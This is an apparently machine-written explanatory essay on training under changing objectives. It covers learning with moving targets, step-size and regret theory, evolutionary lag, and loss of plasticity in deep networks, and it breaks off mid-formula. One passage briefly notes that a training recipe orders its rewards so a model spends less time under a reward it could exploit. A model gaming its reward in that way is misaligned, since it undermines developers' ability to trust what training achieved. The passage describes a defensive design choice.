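# Open-endedness and shifting objectives in machine learning training

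## Objectives, environments and selection: the basic terms

Machine learning fits a model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to data or experience. Usually, a designer first chooses an objective, a quantity that measures how well the model does, and a procedure then changes the parameters in small steps to raise that quantity (or lower it, if it measures error). Living things evolved by natural selection without anyone choosing an objective. What helped an organism leave offspring depended on its climate, food, parasites and rivals, all of which kept changing, and whether evolution selected for any one thing is still disputed.

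Some researchers suspect that fixed objectives limit machine learning, and have built systems whose tasks, rewards or opponents change as the learner improves. A related field studies open-endedness. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. Much of the argument depends on what it means for an objective to change, which requires defining a few terms.

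### Three ways to improve a player

A small neural network can play tic-tac-toe by taking a board as input and outputting a probability for each empty square. Its few thousand parameters determine the probabilities it outputs for each board.

Suppose there is a record of an expert's games for the network to imitate. Imitation needs a loss, a number that is large when the network's prediction is poor. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's move: at a probability of 0.20 the loss is 1.61, at 0.25 it is 1.39. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

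θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over many boards.

Now take the expert away, so that the network can only play. A win earns +1, a draw 0 and a defeat −1. This number is a reward, and the objective in reinforcement learning is to make the total reward as large as possible. The referee's verdict is not a smooth function of the parameters, so there is no direct way to differentiate it. Lakhani and Pienaar (2025), in *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives*, set out the usual way round. Let x be a game, f(x) its result and p(x; θ) the probability of that game under the current parameters. The objective is the expected result, J(θ) = E[f(x)], and its gradient is

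∇J(θ) = E[f(x) ∇ log p(x; θ)]

In practice, the network plays a batch of games, and the procedure makes the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less probable. This is still a gradient step, but it goes uphill and uses an estimated gradient. The probability of a game depends on both the network's moves and the opponent's replies, which becomes important once the opponent learns too.

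An evolutionary algorithm needs no gradient. It starts with a population of, say, 100 networks with random parameters. Each network plays 50 games, and its average result is its fitness. Selection keeps the best 20. The algorithm then makes five copies of each survivor, with small random changes to every copy's parameters (mutation), and these 100 copies form the next generation. Many versions also recombine the parameters of two parents. Lakhani and Pienaar, who use tic-tac-toe as one of their test tasks, compare such an algorithm with random search, which draws new candidates every time and keeps the best one found so far. Random search has no inheritance, so the comparison tests whether breeding from earlier winners helps.

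The fitness in this example is the same average result that reinforcement learning was increasing, and the designer fixed it beforehand. Evolutionary algorithms and gradient descent can each be used with either a fixed or a changing target, so it is easy to credit "evolution" with the effects of a changing target.

### Five kinds of change

The general word for training in which the data, the reward or the other learners change over time is non-stationary. It has a strict meaning in probability theory, which *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates: a random process Z is stationary if, for any set of times and any delay τ,

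P(Z at t₁, …, tₖ) = P(Z at t₁+τ, …, tₖ+τ)

An opponent who moves at random is stationary, because the odds of each move stay the same even if every game is different, whereas one who studies past defeats is nonstationary. Reinforcement learning researchers use "nonstationary" more broadly, for any setting in which relevant parts of the interaction change as it goes on. The broad use can mislead, because a player that improves also reaches different positions. The positions in a network's thousandth game will not resemble those in its first, even if the rules and the opponent's way of replying have stayed the same.

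The term covers at least five different events. The mildest is a change in the inputs. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets different lighting through the day. The lighting changes the images but not their correct labels, since a pedestrian at dusk is still a pedestrian.

The correct answer for a given input, or the reward for a given action, can also change. The same work cites stock prices, where the relation between market figures and prices may shift so that numbers that once preceded a rise now precede a fall. Similarly, a new house rule in tic-tac-toe under which three in a row loses would change the best move even though the boards look the same. Old experience then becomes harmful. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) makes this point about models trained to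 imitate histories with high returns. In some real cases, both the inputs and the correct answers change. When flu becomes common in winter, different patients come to the clinic, and a fever is also better evidence of flu than it was in July, so the best diagnosis for identical symptoms changes.

An agent's environment can also change because other agents in it are learning. A tic-tac-toe opponent who used to fall for a corner trap learns to block it, and a move that won last week now leads to a draw. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) uses the word "opponent" for any other agent in the environment, friendly or hostile. The broad term is apt because a teammate who changes habits disrupts a learned routine just as a rival does.

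A fourth possibility arises when a procedure has several objectives and adds them up with weights. Lakhani and Pienaar describe a common addition to the reward in reinforcement learning, a bonus for keeping some randomness in the choice of action:

J(θ) + λ × (average randomness of the moves)

If a designer lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.01 halfway through training, both objectives remain but their relative importance changes. The bonus for unpredictable play is now a tenth as large, so it no longer makes up for the careless moves it used to offset.

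Last, the set of objectives can change. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports on a family of six open language models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team found that extensive training on long tasks left its small models prone to repetitive loops. It added a short final stage for the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, which trains them on preference pairs mined from their own looping outputs. The largest model had no such stage.

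The distinctions between these five depend partly on how the changes are described. Adding an objective is mathematically the same as raising its weight from zero, but in practice it differs because nobody had planned for it. A change of rule can also become a change of input. If a card beside the tic-tac-toe board shows which house rule is in force, one network can learn to complete rows when it gets the first card and avoid them when it gets the second. A change of reward causes harm when nothing in the input indicates the change.

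### A fixed rule and a moving target

A Go program's training objective can change even though the rules of Go stay the same. The rules fix the function J(θ, φ), the probability that a program with parameters θ beats an opponent with parameters φ. But at time t, training only tries to increase J(θ, φₜ), the probability of beating the current opponent, and this objective changes if φₜ changes.

Suppose program A relies on a sharp opening and beats the current opponent 75% of the time, while the quieter program B wins 55%. The opponent then learns to counter the opening, and A's win rate drops to 45% while B's stays at 55%. Selection now favours B instead of A, although the rules have not changed. The objective is fixed if the term means J, but it has moved if the term means J with the current opponent filled in. This ambiguity is greatest in self-play, where the opponent is a copy or past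 version of the learner, so the learner's own progress changes the objective in the second sense.

A more useful question is whether there is one unchanging score that the whole procedure raises. The score must give a number to any version of the learner, from any point in training. It must also be possible to write the score down before the run ends, since otherwise "closeness to the final model" would qualify for every procedure. The score only has to rise over the run as a whole, because single steps based on noisy estimates often lower it.

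The Go program could be judged by several unchanging scores, such as its average win rate over a fixed panel of opponents or its win rate against the most dangerous member of that panel. If the panel consists of the opponent before and after its lesson, A has the better average (60% to B's 55%) and B has the better worst case (55% to A's 45%), so which one is ahead depends on the score chosen. Fixed rules do not guarantee that training against a changing opponent raises either score, so any improvement has to be measured.

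A change in the inputs usually passes the test. Accuracy over day and night driving together is a single score, although a long spell of night driving may lower it temporarily. The hidden change of house rule fails. One could average a player's results under both rules, but training under the first rule and then the second optimizes only one half of that average at a time, and where the rules conflict, the later training undoes the earlier training. Changing weights also fail, unless the bonus for randomness was only ever a means of finding better moves. In that case, the win rate was the score throughout and λ was a training aid. *General Machine Learning* (2026) makes a related distinction in more abstract terms, arguing that theories of distribution shift suit cases in which the law that generates the data changes, but leave out cases in which the evaluator changes.

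### The stages of a language model

By this test, the phrase "fixed-objective training" already simplifies what happens to a current language model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into pre-training, which gives a model its broad base of information, and post-training, which refines it for use. Pre-training has a plain objective. The model receives a stretch of text and must predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the procedure maximises

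J(θ) = E[Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)]

which is the tic-tac-toe imitation loss with the sign turned round and the author of the text in the expert's place.

*K2-Horizon* trained a single 7-billion-parameter model with next-token prediction, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and preference training. Pre-training used about 22 trillion tokens. Mid-training then continued with the same objective on more carefully curated text and lengthened the passages the model could handle. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, the model attempted tasks, a verifier scored the outcomes, and updates made successful attempts more likely. Next came supervised fine-tuning on 250 billion tokens of demonstrations, and finally preference training to discourage loops.

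Supervised fine-tuning shows the same ambiguity as the Go example. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it keeps the loss function of pre-training and changes only the examples, which are now instructions paired with the desired responses. The objective is formally unchanged, but the correct output for the same input is different. A model fresh from pre-training treats an instruction as text to be continued, and a likely continuation of a quiz question is another quiz question. After fine-tuning, the correct continuation is the answer.

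Preference training more often starts from people's judgements than from feedback a model generates itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who help improve its models through preference selection. In the classic version, a second model learns to predict such choices, and its predictions become the reward. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

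Developers differ over which stages to use and in what order. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe of eight stages, from supervised fine-tuning through six rounds of reinforcement learning to preference training. The rewards that are hardest to cheat come first and the softest come last, so that the model spends less time under a reward it could exploit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without preference-based reinforcement learning, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the reinforcement learning data. In *Limite 1B* (2026), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alternate. Training of the smallest K2-Horizon model alternated between mathematics and coding after reinforcement learning on mathematics had made its outputs too uniform. Its developers made that change themselves, in response to the state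 of the learner.

Some training steps don't optimize any objective. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists separately, then merged their parameters directly in minutes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also combines specialists, but it uses distillation, in which one model learns to match the output probabilities of several specialist teachers. This adds another loss.

It is hard to find one score that such a pipeline raises from start to finish. The likelihood of web text does not qualify, because reinforcement learning and preference training do not aim to raise it. Performance on a fixed list of benchmarks is a better candidate, and developers do use benchmarks to guide training. The K2 Team, for example, chose its pre-training mix by predicted benchmark scores and used later evaluations to inform the stages that followed. But people make these choices between runs, and no gradient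 step computes the overall result. Nor does every stage improve performance on the list. Chang and colleagues warn that their ordering of stages does not protect earlier gains, because every stage updates the same parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, their model scored 67.8 after the stage that trained it for such work and 65.6 at the end of the pipeline, a drop small enough to be noise. On Multi-challenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, the score rose from 55.8 after the instruction-following stage to 65.8 at the end, although none of the four later stages targeted it.

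## Following a moving target: step size, lag and switching speed

Developers change a language model's objective a few times, at moments they choose. An objective that never stops moving is harder to follow, and a model with one parameter is enough to show how well gradient steps can track it. Suppose a program estimates the temperature of a lake from noisy thermometer readings. The lake warms and cools unpredictably, so today's best estimate will be slightly wrong tomorrow, and the program has only those readings to correct it with.

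### A target that drifts

Write wₜ for the true temperature at step t and xₜ for the estimate. The reading is yₜ = wₜ + vₜ, where the thermometer's error vₜ averages zero and has variance r (its average squared size). If the loss is half the squared difference between estimate and reading, its gradient is xₜ − yₜ, and a gradient step with step size a gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + a(yₜ − xₜ)

The temperature then moves by a random amount dₜ, with mean zero and variance q. A path made of such moves is a random walk. The error eₜ = xₜ − wₜ therefore follows

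eₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)eₜ + avₜ − dₜ

Each step removes a fraction a of the old error but lets in a fraction a of the thermometer's error, and the lake's own movement adds to the total. The three contributions are independent, so their variances add. Once the error variance has settled at a steady value P, it satisfies P = (1 − a)²P + a²r + q, which gives

P = (q + a²r) / (a(2 − a))

*Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed, 2020) derives a bound for a much wider class of learning rules, and the bound reduces to this expression for the lake.

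With q = 0.01 and r = 1, a cautious step of a = 0.01 gives a P of about 0.51, almost all of it from lag behind the moving temperature. With a = 0.5 the lag nearly disappears, but every bad reading shifts the estimate sharply, and P is 0.35. Setting the derivative of P to zero gives ra² + qa − q = 0, so the best step is about 0.095, where P is 0.105. For small steps, P is roughly q/(2a) + ar/2. The first term comes from lag and the second from noise, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976) found the same balance for filters that adjust their own weights by gradient steps, in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter*.

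If the noise is Gaussian, no other method would do better on this problem. The Kalman filter computes the best possible estimate in that case, and for a random walk it settles on a fixed step size K. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the equations, which for r = 1 are K = P/(P + 1) and P = K + q. With q = 0.01, they again give K = 0.095. The remaining error of 0.105 comes from the lake's drift and the thermometer's noise, and no update rule would remove it.

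A random walk often doubles back, which makes it fairly easy to follow. Suppose the temperature instead rises by 0.1 at every step, so each move has the same squared size as before. The estimate then trails by a constant 0.1/a. At a = 0.095 the average squared error is about 1.16, worse than copying the latest reading. The best step size rises to about 0.31, where the error is 0.29. Vlaski and colleagues find more generally that the cost of lag grows as 1/a when the drift averages zero and as 1/a² when it does not.

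Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, cover both kinds of drift for losses shaped like a bowl with curvature of at least μ. After the effect of the starting point has died away, the squared error is at most a constant times

aσ²/μ + (Δ/(μa))²

where σ² is the noise variance of the gradient and Δ is the typical size of a move. The best step is then proportional to the cube root of Δ²/σ², whereas for the random walk it was close to the square root of q/r. The bound has to allow for a target that always moves the same way, so it recommends larger steps.

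*Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (Khodadadian, 2026) proves that, for a one-number model with Gaussian noise, a well-chosen constant step matches the lowest achievable worst-case error up to a constant factor, even against estimators that see future observations. The result holds within stated ranges of total movement, and the constant is loose, since the proven upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 8,000. Choosing the step also requires knowing how noisy the observations are and how much the target moves. Khodadadian addresses this by running several trackers with different step sizes and combining their predictions, which requires an extra unbiased observation of the target.

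Momentum makes tracking harder. It carries a fraction β, often 0.9, of the previous step into the next. This smooths out noise when the target is fixed, but when the target drifts, the old gradients point to where it used to be. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, show that after an abrupt change the parameters lag for a time proportional to 1/(1 − β). At a given step size, the noise term in their bound also grows by 1/(1 − β), which is a factor of ten when β is 0.9. Their lower bound covers only step sizes below a cap that shrinks with (1 − β)², so it applies only to momentum tuned for guaranteed stability.

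### Step sizes that shrink to zero

If the step size at step t is 1/t, the estimate is the plain average of all readings so far. This is ideal for a lake whose temperature never changes, because the error variance, r/t, goes to zero. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023) find in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* that their optimal schedule for linear regression approaches 1/t when the data distribution is fixed.

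With a wandering lake the average fails, since a reading from the first day counts as much as today's. If the temperature moves just after step j, only the later readings reflect the move, so the average misses a fraction j/t of it. Squaring the missed fractions and adding them up gives an error variance of

q(1² + 2² + … + (t − 1)²)/t² ≈ qt/3

plus r/t for the thermometer. At q = 0.01 and r = 1, the average is at its best after about 17 readings. After 300 it is no better than the latest reading alone, and after 10,000 its error variance is about 33. A slower decay only postpones the trouble. The lag term q/(2a) grows without limit for any schedule that sends a to zero, as long as the lake keeps wandering.

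This matters for large models because developers commonly lower the learning rate (the step size) along a cosine curve to almost zero by a preset final step. That is sensible if the data will not change again and the developers then freeze the model, since the decay removes noise and no later steps are needed. If they instead continue training on new data, the steps are too small for the model to adapt to it. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tests a schedule that holds the rate constant for most of the run and decays it only at the end. Training on the next dataset resumes at the constant rate from a copy saved just before the decay.

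Cutler and colleagues decay the step size towards the value that tracks best instead of towards zero, halving the remaining gap at each stage. When drift is small relative to noise, this reaches the same accuracy sooner than using that value from the start, because the large early steps cover the initial distance quickly. The schedule by Fahrbach and colleagues also raises the step size again when the target moves. In their example with a shift every 40 steps, the step size jumps to its maximum of 0.1 at each shift and falls until the next. The method requires the size of each shift. When this is unknown, they estimate it from how far the model's parameters have recently moved.

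### Switching between two goals

Some objectives jump back and forth. Suppose a model with one parameter x trains on the loss (x − 1)² for K steps, then on (x + 1)² for K steps, and so on. The gradient of (x − 1)² is 2(x − 1), so a step with learning rate 0.05 moves x a tenth of the way to 1. After K steps, the distance to 1 is c = 0.9^K times what it was at the start.

The parameter soon settles into a regular swing between −s and s. A phase that aims at 1 starts at a distance of 1 + s and ends at a distance of 1 − s, so 1 − s = c(1 + s), and

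s = (1 − c)/(1 + c)

| Steps per phase (K) | Swing (s) | Loss on the current goal at the end of its phase | Loss on the other goal at that point | Average loss on the current goal during a phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 3.18 | 0.82 |
| 100 | nearly 1 | nearly 0 | nearly 4 | 0.21 |

With K = 1 the parameter x stays close to 0, which minimizes the average of the two losses, x² + 1. The average loss during a phase is slightly higher than the 1.00 it would be if x stayed at 0, because x is always closer to the goal that has just ended. With K = 100 the parameter learns each goal almost perfectly and completely forgets the previous one.

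The same reasoning applies to other smooth losses. If the parameters move only a little in a full cycle, the gradients hardly change within it. K steps on L₁ followed by K steps on L₂ then move the parameters by about −ηK(∇L₁ + ∇L₂), the same as 2K steps on the average of L₁ and L₂. Fast switching therefore amounts to training on the average objective, whereas under slow switching the model learns each objective and forgets the previous one. Ordinary training relies on fast switching, because each batch of examples defines a slightly different loss and shuffling the data changes the loss often enough for the differences to average out.

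Whether the goal switches quickly or slowly depends on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.05, the distance to the goal takes about ten steps to fall by two thirds, so a phase of 100 steps is slow. At 0.0005, the same phase produces a swing of only 0.05. A developer can therefore make a sequence of separate goals act much like their average by lowering the learning rate, but lowering it this much also makes the model take a hundred times as long to reach that average.

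The two goals in this example need different values of the same number. A large network can learn more than one skill, but it can still lose earlier abilities when training switches to a new goal, which researchers call forgetting. Goals built from the same sub-problems may interfere with each other less than these two.

### Dynamic regret

The average loss during a phase rewards slow switching, and the loss on the other goal penalises it, so the choice of score decides which switching time looks better. Theorists who study moving targets mostly use dynamic regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best moving solution:

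R(T) = Σₜ [Lₜ(xₜ) − Lₜ(xₜ*)]

Here Lₜ is the loss function at step t and xₜ* is its minimum. Static regret instead compares the learner with one fixed solution. In the switching example, the best fixed solution has a loss of 1 per step. The best moving solution has zero loss, so the table's average losses during a phase are also the dynamic regret per step. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines dynamic regret the same way, comparing the learner with the best policy at each moment.

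A learner can behave erratically and still have low dynamic regret. Fahrbach and colleagues made a target jump every 100 steps and tracked it using four constant learning rates from 0.003 to 0.1. The highest rate produced the most erratic path and the lowest regret.

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low against arbitrary change. Suppose a coin toss decides at every step whether the target is 1 or −1, and the learner must choose x before the toss. Its best choice is 0, for a loss of 1 each time, whereas the moving solution always matches the target and has no loss. Every learner's expected regret after T steps is therefore at least T. To prove anything useful, theorists have to assume a limit on the total change.

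*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) introduced such a limit, the variation budget V, on the sum of the differences between successive losses. Regret per step can shrink to zero if V grows more slowly than T, so that the average change per step also shrinks to zero. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) imposes a similar condition on changes in the gradient, for losses that need not be bowl-shaped.

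With noisy feedback, a standard result is that regret grows as V^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves the corresponding lower bound for a learner that sees only a noisy reward for each action it takes. The proof divides time into blocks of H steps. In each block, the environment uses one of several settings that differ by about 1/√H, too little for H noisy observations to separate reliably. The learner therefore loses about 1/√H per step, or T/√H in total. The environment changes by about 1/√H in each of the T/H blocks, so its total change is about T/H^(3/2). Setting this equal to the budget V gives H = (T/V)^(2/3), which makes the total loss V^(1/3) T^(2/3). For a million steps and V = 1,000, the blocks are 100 steps long and the regret is on the order of 100,000, or 0.1 per step.

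Besbes and colleagues proposed a method that restarts gradient descent every (T/V)^(2/3) steps, the same length as the blocks in that proof. Each restart discards earlier information because it has become misleading. The interval between restarts depends on V, which a learner rarely knows in advance, but *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a method that achieves the same rate without knowing V, up to logarithmic factors.

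These guarantees of vanishing regret don't apply to the lake. Its average movement per step never shrinks to zero, so even the best tracker keeps incurring regret. Remembering an earlier goal also doesn't reduce dynamic regret unless that goal comes back.

### Populations behind a moving optimum

Population geneticists apply a similar model to species in a changing climate. For example, birds have an optimal date θ for laying their first egg, the date best for raising chicks, and it moves by k per generation as springs warm. *Evolutionary rescue from climate change* models laying dates with the Lande equation, in which the population's mean trait z̄ changes each generation by its genetic variance V_G times the strength of selection (halved in that model, because it treats selection on one sex at a time). If fitness follows a bell curve around the optimum with squared width V_S, the strength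 of selection on the mean is (θ − z̄)/V_S. The mean then moves a fraction V_G/V_S of the way to the optimum each generation, and this fraction corresponds to the step size a.

The lag stops growing when the population moves as far in a generation as the optimum does:

lag = k V_S / V_G

*Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* credits this result to the biologists Michael Lynch and Russell Lande. It corresponds to the lag of 0.1/a between the estimate and the temperature of a steadily warming lake. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* finds that selection on the timing of seasonal events in wild animals was nonzero and showed no trend over the years, which fits a constant lag.

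A gradient learner that trails its target has a higher loss but can go on following indefinitely. A population that trails leaves fewer offspring and may die out. Let g be its growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) when the mean is at the optimum. A lag reduces this rate by lag²/(2V_S), so the population shrinks once the lag exceeds √(2gV_S). Combining this with the formula for the lag gives the critical rate of change:

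k_c = V_G √(2g/V_S)

For example, the trait can be measured in standard deviations, with V_G = 0.5, V_S = 25 and g = 0.5. If the optimum moves 0.05 standard deviations per generation, the population trails it by 2.5 and still grows. At 0.1 per generation, the population trails by 5 and only just replaces itself. If the optimum moves any faster, the population eventually goes extinct.

Real populations can also keep up through plasticity. In the extended model in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity*, individual birds lay earlier in warm springs without any genetic change, which can reduce how far the population has to evolve. Even so, sustainable rates of change seem to be low. Across the populations and selection regimes in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, the median trait change was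 0.056 standard deviations per generation and the median time to extinction was 141 generations. Long-term survival was common only under slow change.

A sudden shift poses a different danger, because the population may shrink while it adapts. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of the theory, explains that the mean trait approaches the new optimum exponentially, much as x approaches 1 within a single phase of the switching example. Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt showed that evolution can rescue a shrinking population only if the initial mismatch is not too large and the population starts out large enough.

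## Forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn

The one-parameter model in the switching example can forget its previous goal, but it approaches the current goal as quickly after a thousand switches as after one. A deep network can also forget, and long training on changing data can make it worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this second problem plasticity loss.

Researchers test for forgetting by checking whether performance on an old task has dropped, and for plasticity loss by comparing the network with a freshly initialised one on a new task. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports plasticity loss without forgetting in a network that learned to classify small photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The network began with five classes and received five more at each of 19 later stages, while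 still training on all the old ones. At every stage, a freshly initialised network trained on the same classes for comparison.

Earlier training helped at first but became a handicap after about 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the long-trained network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one, even though it had made 4,000 passes through its data and the fresh network only 200. The long-trained network had not forgotten the old classes, since its accuracy on a class did not depend on when the class was added.

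### Two thousand tasks in a row

The same team's main experiment used a much longer sequence. Each task was to tell apart two classes of photograph, such as cats and houses, from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A thousand classes give about half a million pairs. Later pairs are no harder on average than earlier ones, so a steady fall in accuracy means that the network is learning less well. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Between tasks, the experimenters reset only the weights leading into the two output units.

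The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, after about six million updates, it had lost much of this ability at every step size. At some step sizes its accuracy was lower than that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and at others it was only slightly higher. Resetting the linear network's output weights resets all of it, so it cannot lose plasticity, which makes it a useful baseline. The deep network's hidden layers had therefore become nearly useless for learning a new pair, or even harmful.

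Resetting the output weights also signals when a task begins, which a learner in the real world would not know. Dohare and colleagues removed this signal in an experiment with handwritten digits that needed less computation. They trained networks on up to 800 tasks in sequence, each with the pixels of 60,000 images scrambled in a new way. Each image was used once per task, and nothing marked the change from one task to the next. Accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but even one with 10,000 units per layer lost some within 150 tasks.

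Plasticity loss can also occur when nobody changes the task. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With floor friction held constant, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. The robot's own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

### How units stop learning

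A network's units can stop learning in several ways. Most of the networks in these experiments use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit computes a total z from its inputs, then outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a unit with one input x, incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Its total is z = wx + b, its output is h, and it adds vh to the network's output y. The gradient for the incoming weight is

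∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂y) × v × f′(z) × x

where f′(z), the slope of the unit, is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Suppose that x always lies between 0 and 1 and that w is 2. If a large update after a change of task pushes b down to −3, then z is never above −1. The slope is now zero for every input, so w and b receive no gradient. The outgoing weight receives none either, because its gradient is (∂L/∂y) × h and h is zero. The unit is dead, and no new task will revive it unless its inputs change.

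Units with a smooth S-shaped response, such as tanh, saturate instead. At z = 2.5, the slope of tanh is about 0.027. Doubling the weights raises z to 5 and reduces the slope to 0.00018, which makes the gradient through the unit about 150 times smaller. Growing weights therefore slow a unit's learning long before it stops completely.

Weight growth also slows learning in networks that rescale the signals in each layer, because only the direction of a unit's weight vector affects the output in these networks. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only about 0.6 degrees. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) describes this as a fall in the effective learning rate.

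Duplicated units remain active but cannot learn different things. Suppose two units both have an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.3. They produce the same output for every input, and they receive the same error signal because their outgoing weights match. Their gradients are therefore identical, so their weights remain identical after each update. A layer of 50 such pairs can only learn what a layer of 50 single units could.

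Dead and duplicated units lower the rank of a layer's activations. In a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit, a dead unit fills its column with zeros, and a duplicate repeats another column. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns, so it limits how many distinct features the next layer can use. In practice, researchers estimate how many independent directions account for nearly all the variation. Dohare and colleagues found that this number fell as plasticity declined, while the share of inactive units rose.

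### Why gradient descent does not repair the damage

A falling rank describes a damaged network but does not explain why further training fails to restore it. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of the parameters. They look for a surface M within the space of all parameter settings such that

∇L(θ) is tangent to M at every θ in M

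If the gradient never points off a surface in parameter space, gradient descent can move the parameters along the surface but not off it. The settings in which our two units have equal weights form such a surface, because each gradient step changes both units by the same amount, whatever the data or labels. If a later task requires two different features, its gradient still cannot separate the units.

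Joudaki and colleagues prove this for dead units and for duplicates. Their proof for duplicates allows individual weights to differ as long as certain sums of weights match. They also tested it by training a small network and building a wider one from copies of its units. The copies stayed together under ordinary gradient descent, and switching to Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, did not separate them.

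Their account also gives a reason why successful training might leave a network unable to learn some later tasks. A network that does well on a fixed task often compresses its inputs into a few features, discarding differences that do not matter for that task. This compression helps it generalise but also moves it towards duplicated units. If the next task depends on a discarded difference, the network may have no gradient with which to recover it.

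Networks can escape these traps more easily than the theorem might suggest. In simple networks, adding noise 1% the size of the gradient for a single step was enough to start separating the duplicate units. Vision transformers also escaped after a small disturbance but did not move far. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also separated duplicates, because two copies receive different gradients when only one of them is active. Yet Dohare and colleagues found that dropout increased plasticity loss in their tests. Duplication is therefore at most one of several causes of plasticity loss, and a method that reduces duplication can make plasticity loss worse.

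Rank is also an unreliable guide to whether a network can learn. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network whose activations have an effective rank of n − 2 on n inputs (98 on 100, for example), but which cannot learn one particular new task at all. Its hidden layer responds identically to two of the inputs, and the task is to output 1 for one of them, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. The error signals from the two inputs cancel in the gradient for the outgoing weights. Those weights are all zero, so the hidden layer receives no gradient either. By contrast, a wide enough random network can remove almost all of the loss in a single step.

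This example is artificial, but it shows that a high rank does not guarantee plasticity. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how strong the gradient is on the new task and how consistent it is across batches. In their experiments, this measure was more reliable than rank at predicting which saved versions of a network would learn best. Unlike rank, it requires some labelled data from the new task.

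### Replacing little-used units

If some units have stopped contributing, one remedy is to replace them. Continual backpropagation, the algorithm that Dohare and colleagues introduced, does this alongside ordinary gradient steps. It keeps a running score u of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm occasionally picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not disturb what the network currently computes. This also gives the new unit a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates, such as 100 or 1,000. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

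On the ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation performed best of the methods tested. On CIFAR-100, it removed the plasticity loss entirely and reached 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes. The earlier preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that continual backpropagation was much less sensitive to its settings than rival methods. In the walking task, however, it was so sensitive that the experimenters added a small penalty on large weights.

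Continual backpropagation resembles natural selection, since it discards the lowest-scoring units and introduces random new ones. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not enough and that sustained learning needs a random component. Their own results do not fully support this, because L2 regularisation kept improving performance on the ImageNet pairs over at least 5,000 tasks without adding any randomness. L2 regularisation penalises the squared size of the weights, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step.

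### Resetting the shape of the weights

Two remedies published in 2026 change the weight matrices as a whole. A weight matrix scales its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called its singular values. If the largest is 4 and the smallest is 0.1, a signal in the weakest direction comes out 40 times smaller than a signal of equal size in the strongest. Gradients passing back through the matrix become uneven in the same way. Both remedies aim to bring all the singular values close to 1.

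Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, do this in one operation whenever new data arrive. Their method replaces each weight matrix W with the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length 1. If W is a tall or square matrix with independent columns, the answer is

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

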